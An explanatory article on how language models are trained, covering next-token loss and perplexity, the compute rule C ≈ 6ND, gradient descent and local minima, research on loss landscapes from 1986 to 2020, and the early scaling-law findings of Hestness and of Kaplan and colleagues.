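# Scaling language models, and whether gradient descent finds good solutions

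## Loss, gradient descent and what it means to get stuck

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a piece of text. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Since about 2017, the most reliable way to improve these models has been to make them larger and train them on more text. Researchers have argued for almost as long about how much this approach can improve them.

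Part of the argument concerns the training method, gradient descent. It changes the model's adjustable numbers a little at a time, in whichever direction improves its predictions fastest from the current position. Because it uses no information about settings further away, it could in principle end at a solution that is better than everything close by but much worse than the best one. People call this getting stuck in a local optimum, but they use the phrase for several different worries, which a little arithmetic helps to tell apart.

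### Next-token prediction and the loss

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model goes through a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the text already contains them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, split 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

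At each position the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) derives this penalty from cross-entropy in information theory. The penalty is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over all the predictions.

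Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling", and count each word as one token. Suppose that a model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.01 after "The", then gives "is" 0.4, then gives "boiling" 0.25. These numbers are made up. The loss is

(−ln 0.01 − ln 0.4 − ln 0.25) / 3 = (4.605 + 0.916 + 1.386) / 3 ≈ 2.30

Two thirds of the total comes from "kettle", which nobody could have guessed from "The" alone. Real text is full of such words, so even an ideal model would have a loss above zero.

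Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^2.30 = 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens. A better model might give the three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8, for a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Some charts label the loss "log-perplexity", which is another name for the same average (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

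Losses are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way. Jurafsky and Martin make this point about perplexity. If a second model split "kettle" into two tokens but gave the whole sentence the same probability, the total penalty of 6.91 would be spread over four predictions instead of three. The loss would drop to 1.73 and the perplexity to 5.6, even though the second model was no better at predicting the sentence.

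Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs judged correct or useful. The loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so finding out whether it can solve a problem requires a separate test.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, and N stands for how many there are. D is the number of tokens in training. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). These quantities matter for the rest of the story because the loss falls with each of them in a regular way, which researchers describe with fitted formulas called scaling laws. A simple rule connects the three:

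C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues obtained the 6 by counting the operations needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. The backward pass calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, which takes about twice as many operations, 4N, bringing the total to 6N. The count leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. For OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and processed up to 1,024 tokens at once, including it would add about 5% to the forward pass, and the percentage grows with longer texts. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training, puts the true factor between 5 and 8 and keeps 6 as its baseline.

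Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the same figure. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about 55 years to do that many.

The rule needs two adjustments for some recent models. Many are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for any one token, so N counts only the active parameters. According to DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, its V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion. Using the full count would overstate the compute by a factor of 33. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token, because the model has to write the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two extra forward passes for each token written,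 which brings the compute per token to roughly 10N.

### Gradient descent on a curve with two valleys

Call the loss f and collect all the parameters in one long list, w. A step of gradient descent is

w_new = w_old − h × ∇f(w_old)

The gradient ∇f is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each measuring how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. The minus sign makes the step go downhill, and the learning rate h sets its length. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, show that a small enough step always lowers f unless every slope is already zero. They also prove that if f is shaped like a single smooth bowl, repeated steps approach its lowest point, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a fixed factor each time. The loss of a neural network does not have that shape, so that proof does not apply to it.

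A single parameter is enough to see what can go wrong. Let

f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.5x, with slope f′(x) = 4x³ − 4x + 0.5

This curve has two valleys with a hump between them near x = 0.13. Consider a run that starts to the right of the hump, at x = 0.5, with learning rate h = 0.1. The slope there is −1, so the first step leads to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The slope at 0.6 is −1.036, so the second step leads to 0.704. The next two steps reach 0.796 and 0.862, and after ten steps x is 0.930, where the slope is almost zero and f is about −0.52. The other valley is deeper, with a floor near x = −1.06, where f is about −1.51. Further steps will never reach it, because the run would have to go uphill to leave the right-hand valley. With this learning rate, the valley a run ends in depends entirely on where it starts. A run from x = 0.2 ends with f at about −0.52, and a run from x = 0.1 ends with f at about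 −1.51.

The floor at 0.93 is a local minimum, a point where any small change raises f. The floor at −1.06 is the global minimum, the lowest point on the whole curve. For a network, the corresponding surface is the loss landscape, where the height at each possible setting of the parameters is the loss.

Even in this toy case, the learning rate can change the result. Starting from x = 1.5, a run with h = 0.1 first steps to 0.7 and then settles in the shallow valley. With h = 0.2, the first step crosses the hump to −0.1, and the run ends in the deep valley. Practical training is also noisy, because each step estimates the slopes from a sample of the text. Kaplan and colleagues typically used about half a million tokens per step. A ball that can only roll downhill is therefore a useful but idealised picture of training.

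A second parameter allows a third kind of flat point, the saddle point. Let g(x, y) = f(x) − y² + y⁴. At x = 0.93, y = 0, both slopes are zero, but moving along x in either direction raises g, while moving along y in either direction lowers it. If a run starts with y at exactly 0, y stays at 0. A run that starts with y = 0.001 escapes slowly. With h = 0.1, y grows by about a fifth per step and takes about 25 steps to reach 0.1, during which g falls by only 0.01. Anyone watching the loss would probably conclude that training had finished, but the loss then drops by a further 0.24.

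A plot of g along x alone would make the same point look like a local minimum, which is the main reason to distrust one-dimensional plots of a network's loss. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters, and at a local minimum of its loss, no small change to one or more of them could lower the loss. Two-dimensional plots are not much more reliable. Petersen and Zech point out that a slice through the landscape in randomly chosen directions will very likely lie at right angles to the path that training took, and so miss the features that mattered.

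The curve is also misleading because it has exactly one best point. Swapping units within a layer of a network, together with their connections, does not change what the network computes, and even ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. A network with one best setting therefore normally has a great many equally good ones in different places, and two training runs that finish far apart may have found the same solution. This does not by itself prove that bad local minima are rare in large networks.

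### Three questions behind one phrase

On the curve, "stuck" meant that the run stopped at −0.52 when −1.51 was available. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether a training run stops at a higher loss than its own network could reach. This is hard to answer directly for large models because nobody knows the lowest loss that the network could reach. Researchers instead use proofs about simplified networks, small tasks with a known best answer, and comparisons between different runs of the same network. They also have to rule out the possibility that the final loss is high because someone ended the run early. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed compute budget was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off, so a model trained that way may not be at a minimum of any kind.

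A low training loss does not guarantee that a model will be useful on new data. A network with enough parameters could memorise its training text and give nearly every next token a probability close to 1. Its training loss would be about as low as possible, but it could still predict unfamiliar sentences badly. Petersen and Zech treat performance on new data, called generalisation, separately from optimisation. A run that misses the lowest training loss may do better on new text than one that finds it. Generalisation is measured on text that the model has not trained on, and Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for this purpose. Held-out text from the same sources is a fairly easy test, though. A model can predict ordinary prose well and still fail at long multiplication, so tests of particular skills matter as well.

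People also use the phrase more loosely, to describe a research field that is stuck. Training large networks on text might be a local optimum, where small changes keep improving the results but a quite different approach would go further. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, took roughly this view before he left Meta. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers.

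Gradient descent is only a metaphor for how researchers search for better methods. Unlike gradient descent, researchers can try several distant ideas at once, and they can abandon a working method for one that is worse at first. A theorem about loss landscapes would not settle whether LeCun is right, because even if training found the global minimum of every network, these could still be the wrong networks. The relevant evidence is whether language models keep improving as developers spend more on them, and whether any rival approach does better at the same cost.

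How long the field would stay stuck also matters to a forecaster. The Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if progress did need a new approach, the delay after its invention could be short. Five years passed between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up, and the large computers now exist. That seems a fair point, provided the new method runs well on the same machines, but it is much harder to estimate how long the discovery itself would take.

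## 1986 to 2020: why large networks seldom get stuck at a high loss

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described how to train networks with several layers using back-propagation, the backward pass that calculates the slope for every parameter. They called local minima its "most obvious drawback", but in their experience a network very rarely stopped at a loss much higher than the best one. They had seen this only in networks with just enough connections to do the task. They explained that each extra connection adds a dimension to the landscape, which may open a path around a barrier that blocks the way in fewer dimensions.

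In 1986 this was an unproven remark based on small experiments. Over the next three decades, theorists looked for conditions under which it was true and cases where it failed.

### Small networks built to get stuck

Each unit in these early networks multiplied its inputs by weights, added them up and passed the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into a fixed range. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert doubted that these networks would scale. Their book *Perceptrons* had set out the limits of simpler networks. In its expanded edition, which *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) quotes, they complained that other researchers wrote as if getting trapped "were rarely a serious problem".

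Other sceptics built examples where training fails. In *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989) used classes of points that a straight line can separate, a task on which the older perceptron training rule always succeeds. In one example, the loss has a single minimum, where the network still misclassifies some points. In another, with only four points in two dimensions, training ends in local minima from a large region of starting settings.

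In the single-minimum example, gradient descent finds the lowest loss, so the fault is in the loss function. Squared error can penalise a point for being too far on the correct side of the line, and the line then shifts to reduce that penalty. *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1989) reported that removing this penalty solves the problem for a network without hidden units, as long as a line can separate the classes. Gradient descent then reaches the global minimum from any starting point.

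They also found a case this repair does not cover. Their network has no hidden units, only four weights and a threshold, and its 125 training examples contradict one another, so no setting fits them all. They proved that its squared error has a local minimum that is not global. If the unit were linear, each example would add a bowl-shaped term to the total loss, and the sum would also be a bowl. A sigmoid flattens the sides of each bowl, so the sum can have separate valleys.

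*On the problem of local minima in backpropagation* (Gori and Tesi, 1992) gives an example of a network that gets stuck even though a setting with zero loss exists. A related example uses the XOR task, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Adding a fifth point in the middle, with a target of 0, creates local minima. *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks*, a demonstration page for the vdkann software, reproduces this case and reports that using more than two hidden units quickly improves training.

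But extra dimensions do not always help. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed that the number of local minima for a single sigmoid unit can grow exponentially with its number of inputs. None of these constructions showed how often training would get stuck on an ordinary task, but they ruled out any theorem that covered every network and dataset.

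### Linear networks have saddle points instead

The first proof in the other direction concerned linear networks, whose units only multiply and add. Several linear layers can compute no more than one, so nobody would use them for difficult tasks. But their loss is not a simple bowl, because the weights of different layers are multiplied together.

The smallest case has two weights, v and w, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is (1 − vw)². At v = w = 0 both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. Increasing v and w together lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it, so the point is a saddle point. Every other point where both slopes are zero satisfies vw = 1 and has a loss of zero.

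Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved a general version for networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the data. Suppose a network has to copy four inputs to four outputs through two hidden units, so it can keep only two of the directions in which the data vary. If the variances along the four main directions are 4, 3, 2 and 1 (made-up numbers), the best network keeps the first two and has an error of 2 + 1 = 3. Each of the other five pairs gives a flat point with a higher error, from 4 to 7. All five are saddle points, because the network can lower its error by turning one of its directions slightly towards a discarded direction with more variance. Settings that use fewer than two directions can also be flat, and those are saddle points too.

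Some of these points are harder to escape than others. At the worst of the five, which keeps variances of 2 and 1, either direction can turn towards either of the two with larger variance. At the best, which keeps 4 and 2, only one exchange lowers the loss. Baldi noted this pattern in *Linear Learning* and warned that saddle points with lower loss could hold up gradient descent for longer.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that linear networks of any depth have no bad local minima under squared loss. He also found that depth adds a worse kind of saddle point. For example, with three layers of one weight each, the loss can be (1 − xyz)², and at x = y = z = 0 the slopes and curvatures are all zero. Increasing all three weights together lowers the loss, but only from 1 to about 0.998 when each reaches 0.1.

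Gradient descent can fail even on a landscape without bad minima. In this three-weight case, Sun and colleagues point to the settings x = −1/k, y = √k, z = 1/k. As k grows, y grows without limit and the loss keeps falling toward 1, so a run that followed this path would never reach a loss below 1.

### The saddle-point argument

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that large nonlinear networks also have many saddle points and few bad minima. At a flat point, the effect of a small step depends on curvature. A network with n parameters has n perpendicular directions whose curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The loss rises on both sides of the point along a direction with positive curvature, and falls on both sides along one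 with negative curvature. The point is a local minimum if all n curvatures are positive, and a saddle point if some are positive and some are negative.

Suppose that each curvature were independently as likely to be positive as negative. With one parameter, half of all flat points would be minima, and with two parameters, a quarter would be. With n parameters, the proportion would be 2⁻ⁿ, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for n = 100. A network with billions of parameters would have practically no local minima, and at almost every flat point the loss would curve downward in about as many directions as upward.

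The coin-toss argument cannot be quite right, because a landscape with a lowest point has at least one minimum. The tosses are not independent, because all the curvatures are eigenvalues of the same table, and the eigenvalues of a random table tend to spread apart. This makes minima even rarer. In the standard Gaussian model with two parameters, both curvatures are positive about 15% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from independent, fair tosses. More importantly, the tosses are not fair, because the chance of a positive curvature depends on how high the loss is.

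Dauphin and colleagues took the relation between loss and curvature from the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean, who had studied random Gaussian landscapes in 2007. At a flat point in such a landscape, a histogram of the curvatures forms a semicircle. The semicircle shifts towards positive values as the loss falls, and at the global minimum all of it is above zero.

If the semicircle extends one unit on either side of its centre and the centre is at 0, half the curvatures are negative. At a lower loss, with the centre at 0.5, about 20% are negative. With the centre at 0.9, only about 2% are, but a landscape with 1,000 parameters would still have around 19 directions leading down. The centre has to shift almost a full unit before a flat point is likely to be a minimum.

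So the coin-toss figure is wrong, but a weaker conclusion holds. Local minima exist, but nearly all of them have a loss close to that of the lowest minimum. A flat point with a much higher loss is almost certainly a saddle point.

A network's loss is not a random Gaussian surface, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks trained to classify images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. They searched for flat points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddle points as well as minima. As predicted, flat points with a higher loss had a larger share of negative curvatures. But the histogram of curvatures had a tall peak near zero, unlike the predicted semicircle. The peak indicates broad plateaus where gradient descent moves slowly.

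They also designed a method that takes larger steps in directions of low curvature and moves away from saddle points. On a network that compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits, ordinary training stalled at an error of 1.0. Starting from that point, their method reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. A small network that predicted text one character at a time also stalled, then improved when they switched to the new method.

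These runs had clearly not reached a local minimum when they stalled. That does not prove that saddle points caused the stall, because gradient descent also slows down in a long, gently sloping valley. Sun and colleagues add that these tests did not use the large, wide networks that later became standard, and they consider it an open question how much saddle points matter compared with local minima.

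Two theoretical papers reached similar conclusions under strong assumptions. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, studied networks of ReLUs, units that output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They assumed that each unit was on or off at random, independently of the network's input. This turned the loss into a polynomial with random coefficients, which physicists had already studied as a model of magnetic materials called spin glasses. In very wide networks under these assumptions, the local minima lie in a band near the lowest loss. Kawaguchi dropped some of the assumptions and proved that every local minimum is global, but he kept the independence assumption for nonlinear networks. In a real network the input determines which units are on, which allows the network to compute more than a linear one can. The two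 results alone therefore give little reason to expect the same landscape in practice.

### Bad minima in nonlinear networks

A hand calculation is enough to show that a ReLU network can have a bad minimum. *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) gives an example with one hidden unit, output v × ReLU(wx + b) + c, and five training points (x, y): (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). With w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the network fits the first three points exactly and outputs 0 for the other two, so its total squared error is 9 + 9 = 18.

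No small change improves on this. The unit is off at the last two points, so only c affects them, and raising c lowers the error at one as fast as it raises the error at the other. With w = −7 and b = −4, the unit instead fits the point at x = −1 and no longer fits those at 4 and 5. The errors are then 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 + 0 = 14. To get there, the unit has to switch from one side of the data to the other, but gradient descent uses only the local slope, which doesn't indicate that switching would reduce the error.

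Sigmoid networks were much harder to trap, and the researchers were impressed by how often the network escaped. They eventually trapped a network with nine parameters using ten data points, by also running gradient descent on the positions of the points until the slopes of the loss fell to zero. At that minimum the network classified four of the ten points correctly, while another setting of its parameters got eight right.

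Świrszcz and colleagues also tested how the risk changes with width, the number of units in a layer. They used XOR and a "flattened" version with its four points moved closer together. The table gives the share of runs that solved each task with ReLUs. Adam is a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

| Hidden units | XOR, gradient descent | Flattened XOR, gradient descent | Flattened XOR, Adam |
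|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 7% |
| 3 | 47% | 33% | 34% |
| 4 | 70% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 68% | 51% |
| 6 | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| 7 | 89% | 86% | 69% |

Two hidden units are enough to solve either task, so any extra units only make training easier, as Rumelhart and colleagues had described. Networks with seven hidden units still failed on the flattened version in 14% of runs with gradient descent and 31% with Adam, a more sophisticated optimiser.

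Larger networks also have bad minima. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) proved in *Truth or Backpropaganda* that ReLU networks of any depth have local minima with the same loss as the minima of linear models. If every unit is on for every training example, the whole network is linear on that data. Small changes to the parameters leave every unit on, so they cannot bring the loss below that of the best linear model.

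Goldblum and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. From an ordinary random start, a network with several layers reached a training loss of 0.0061. When they started it at a copy of a trained linear classifier, the loss only fell from 1.5702 to 1.5699. When they started it with a large constant added to every unit's total, the final loss was 2.33, slightly worse than guessing (−ln 0.1 = 2.30). The experiment shows that the usual way of choosing the starting parameters, which they point out researchers refined over many years, is part of why training works. It does not show that ordinary runs are at risk of getting stuck, because the unusual starts were chosen deliberately.

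### Bad minima and bad basins in wide networks

Making a network wider does not always remove bad local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Almost All Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) showed that for any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, there are targets that create a bad local minimum in a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids, however wide it is. Theorists had believed for years that they had proved such networks have no bad minima when they have at least as many hidden units as training examples. The paper also extended its result to deep networks with many other smooth activation functions (the curves that units apply to their totals).

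The old proof had established that an arbitrarily small nudge from any point leads to the start of a downhill path to the global minimum. That sounds as if it excludes bad minima, but it does not. Sun and colleagues give a two-parameter example with the loss

F(v, w) = (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)²

The loss is 1 everywhere on the line w = 1. Where v is positive, moving w in either direction raises the loss, so these points are local minima. Where v is negative, moving w lowers the loss, and at v = −1 it falls to zero near w = 3.83. So from a bad minimum at v = 1, one can move along the line to v = −1 without raising the loss, and then change w to lower it.

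A bad basin is a stricter idea than a bad minimum, because any path out of the basin has to climb first, as on the curve with two valleys. The line in this example contains bad minima but is not a bad basin. Li, Ding and Sun (2018) proved in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* that a deep network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. The proof covers any continuous activation function and the usual losses, provided that the training inputs all differ. The threshold is sharp in the sense that, with one unit fewer, they could construct a network and a dataset with a bad basin.

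This supports the geometric explanation of 1986, because enough extra dimensions provide a way around every barrier. But gradient descent may not be able to follow that way around, because every slope is zero along the line w = 1, and a run that lands exactly at v = 1 stays there. Sun and colleagues conjecture that noise would dislodge such a run and that few starting points lead to one.

### Why very wide networks reach near-zero training loss

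Instead of showing that the whole landscape is harmless, a proof can follow gradient descent and show that it never visits the harmful parts. The simplest version uses squared error. Let e be the list of a network's errors on its n training examples, and let the loss be F = |e|²/n, the average squared error. Let G be a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The gradient of the loss is then

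∇F = (2/n) G e

If the columns of G are linearly independent, nonzero errors cannot cancel out, so this gradient is zero only where the network fits the data perfectly.

The same table also determines how fast training goes. Let K = GᵀG, which measures how much a parameter change that helps one example affects each of the others. In the limit of very small steps, the errors change at the rate −(2/n)Ke. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some positive number λ, the loss approaches zero at least as fast as exp(−4λt/n), where t is training time.

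The remaining difficulty is that K changes during training, so λ could shrink to zero. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that K stays the same throughout training in the limit of infinite width. In a very wide layer, tiny changes to many weights are enough to correct the output, so the network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting point. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019) and papers by several other groups proved that a large finite width is also enough.

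According to Sun and colleagues, these proofs need n² or more units per layer, ignoring constants. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would be at least 2.5 billion units in every layer. Networks in practice are far narrower, and their weights move further during training. Experiments by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), which Sun and colleagues cite, found that the linear approximation trains differently from the real network. Goldblum and colleagues measured K in practical networks and found that the theory's predictions failed. In ResNets, a widely used design with shortcut connections between layers, the trend with width was the opposite of the one predicted. The proofs show that gradient descent can solve a problem with a highly irregular loss when the network is wide enough, but they probably do not describe how ordinary networks learn.

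### Low-loss paths between solutions

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) measured the loss of practical networks along a straight line from each network's random starting point to its trained solution. The loss fell all the way, apart from an occasional small bump near the start. Training does not follow this line, but a loss landscape full of high ridges would probably have produced a rougher profile.

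If two runs of the same network start from different random settings, the straight line between their solutions crosses a region of high loss, so the solutions seem to lie in separate valleys. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found that a curved path between such solutions can avoid the region of high loss.

Garipov and colleagues joined the two solutions, θ₁ and θ₂, with a curve that bends towards a third point, ψ:

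θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂

The curve runs from one solution at t = 0 to the other at t = 1. They kept both ends fixed and used gradient descent to adjust ψ until the average loss along the curve was low. For a ResNet with 164 layers, trained to sort pictures into 100 classes, the loss was nearly constant along the finished curve. Draxler and colleagues searched for a path whose highest loss was as low as possible and also found almost no barrier.

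The apparent valleys were therefore parts of one connected region of low loss, at least for the image classifiers in these studies. This is the strongest evidence that the idea of isolated valleys is misleading for large networks. It does not show how close the region is to the global minimum, but the training losses were near zero and the loss cannot be negative, so the global minimum could be only slightly lower.

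### When a low training loss is no use

By 2017, experiments had shown that large image classifiers could reach a training loss near zero even on meaningless data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labelled as a truck. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned the assigned label for all 50,000 images, and training took only modestly longer than with the true labels. The network classified about 10% of new images correctly, the rate expected from guessing, while the same network trained on true labels scored about 86%. Networks could also fit random labels when the images themselves were random noise.

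Gradient descent found a nearly perfect fit even with random labels, which destroy most of the helpful structure in real data. This counts against the suggestion by Świrszcz and colleagues that gradient descent behaves well only because of that structure. Network size seems to matter more, at least for reaching a low training loss.

Random labels contain no pattern, so no network could generalise from them. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tested whether a network could fit the true labels perfectly and still do badly on new images. They trained networks first on random labels, then on the correct ones. Without regularisation (techniques such as penalising large weights or training on altered copies of the images), gradient descent reached a near-perfect fit to the correct labels, but the networks did much worse on new images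 than normally trained networks with about the same training loss.

Training first on random labels had left these networks in a part of the loss landscape where the nearest perfect fit to the training data generalised poorly. They were stuck, but this could not be detected from the training loss. With regularisation, the random-label stage did no lasting harm. Regularisation changes the landscape both near the minima and far from them, and it can keep the weights changing after the network has fitted the training data.

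It is less clear why regularisation helps. The usual explanation for penalising large weights, that small weights make simpler networks, is unlikely to be the whole reason. Goldblum and colleagues instead pushed the overall size of the weights towards a value larger than normal training produced. A ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 scored 94.9% on new images, compared with 94.1% with the usual penalty and 93.5% with none.

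Another popular explanation is that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. The loss on new data is a slightly different surface from the training loss, so its valleys may be displaced a little. A displacement of 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 in a valley with a curvature of 4, but by 1 in a valley with a curvature of 200. In support of this explanation, Keskar and colleagues (2016) reported that training with very large batches of examples per step led to sharper minima and worse results on new data. Flat minima may also be easier to find, because a wide valley takes up more of the landscape.

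Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that a minimum can be made as sharp as one likes without changing the network's outputs. For example, a network with a single ReLU might compute v × ReLU(wx) and be trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. Near a solution with positive weights, the loss is (1 − vw)², and its largest curvature at the minimum is 2(v² + w²). This is 4 at v = w = 1 and about 200 at v = 10 and w = 0.1. The two settings give identical outputs for every input, since multiplying w by 0.1 and v by 10 cancels out. They must therefore generalise equally well, even though one minimum is about fifty times as sharp.

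Raw curvature therefore cannot explain why a solution is good. The objection does not rule out a measure that gives the same value for equivalent settings, and gradient descent might still favour flat minima among those it can reach. Goldblum and colleagues estimated a largest curvature of about 114,000 at the bad minimum inherited from a linear classifier, compared with 24 after normal training. The difference is suggestive, but they acknowledged that sharpness is hard to measure correctly, and their bad minimum also had a high training loss.

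### What was settled by 2020

Researchers proved that linear networks under squared loss have no bad local minima, and that nonlinear networks in general can have them, even when very wide. Still, networks with more units in a layer than training examples have no bad basins, and gradient descent provably trains extremely wide networks to near-zero loss. Sun and colleagues knew of no proof that ordinary gradient descent converges for networks of realistic width and any depth under mild assumptions about the data.

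For practical networks, the evidence came mainly from experiments, the best of which used image classifiers large enough to fit every training example. When initialized and trained in the usual way, these networks seldom stopped at a high training loss. That finding applies to the tasks tested, and gradient descent still cannot learn some functions that a network could represent.

Sun and colleagues divide the gap between a trained network's loss and the global minimum into the loss that unlimited further training would remove and the loss that would remain even then. Theories of local minima address only the second part. Both parts are close to zero in an image classifier trained until it fits all its training data. Neither is known to be small in language models, whose training usually stops early, so researchers could not assume that the results from before 2020 applied to them.

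## 2017 to 2022: the discovery that loss falls predictably with size and data

The experiments on image classifiers mostly tested whether a network could fit its training set. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how much a network's error on new data falls as its training set grows. They used roughly 50 years of GPU time to test this on machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on portions of each training set, starting with a small fraction and roughly doubling the size each time. For each portion, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on held-out data.

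In all four areas the error followed a power law,

error = a × m^(−b)

where m is the amount of training data and a and b are constants that come from the fit. On a chart with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and b is its steepness. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). For models that predicted text word by word, b was about 0.066, so a doubling lowered the loss by 4.5%. At that rate, lowering the loss by 10% takes about five times as much text, and halving it would take about 39,000 times as much. Most earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, with which four times or twice as much data would be enough to halve the error. None of the theories explained the smaller values.

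Changing the network's design moved the line up or down but hardly changed its slope. Recurrent networks were the standard design for text at the time, and two quite different kinds had almost the same exponent. For models that predicted single characters, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam lowered the loss by about 5% but changed the exponent b only from 0.0936 to 0.0954.

The trend line also helped reveal bad training runs. Once Hestness and colleagues were training word models on 10% of their text data, and character models on 2%, the losses began to drift above the trend. This prompted them to search harder for good settings, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. So these networks could reach a lower loss than gradient descent had first found. The first runs may not have been at local minima, but without the trend line the researchers would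 have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### Kaplan and colleagues' advice to build bigger models

Hestness and colleagues had mainly varied the amount of data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) proposed a way to predict error from data and model size together. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then did the same for transformers, with compute as a third variable. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

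"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities, parameters, training tokens and compute, as long as the other two were plentiful. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2, which has 48 narrower layers.

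Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for data. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Because large models learned more from each token than small ones did, the most efficient use of compute was to train a large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

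Kaplan and colleagues also saw that this advice could not hold forever. If data grows that slowly, the power law for data eventually predicts a higher loss than the power law for compute, and they cannot both be right. The two predictions cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, estimates the team considered uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction.

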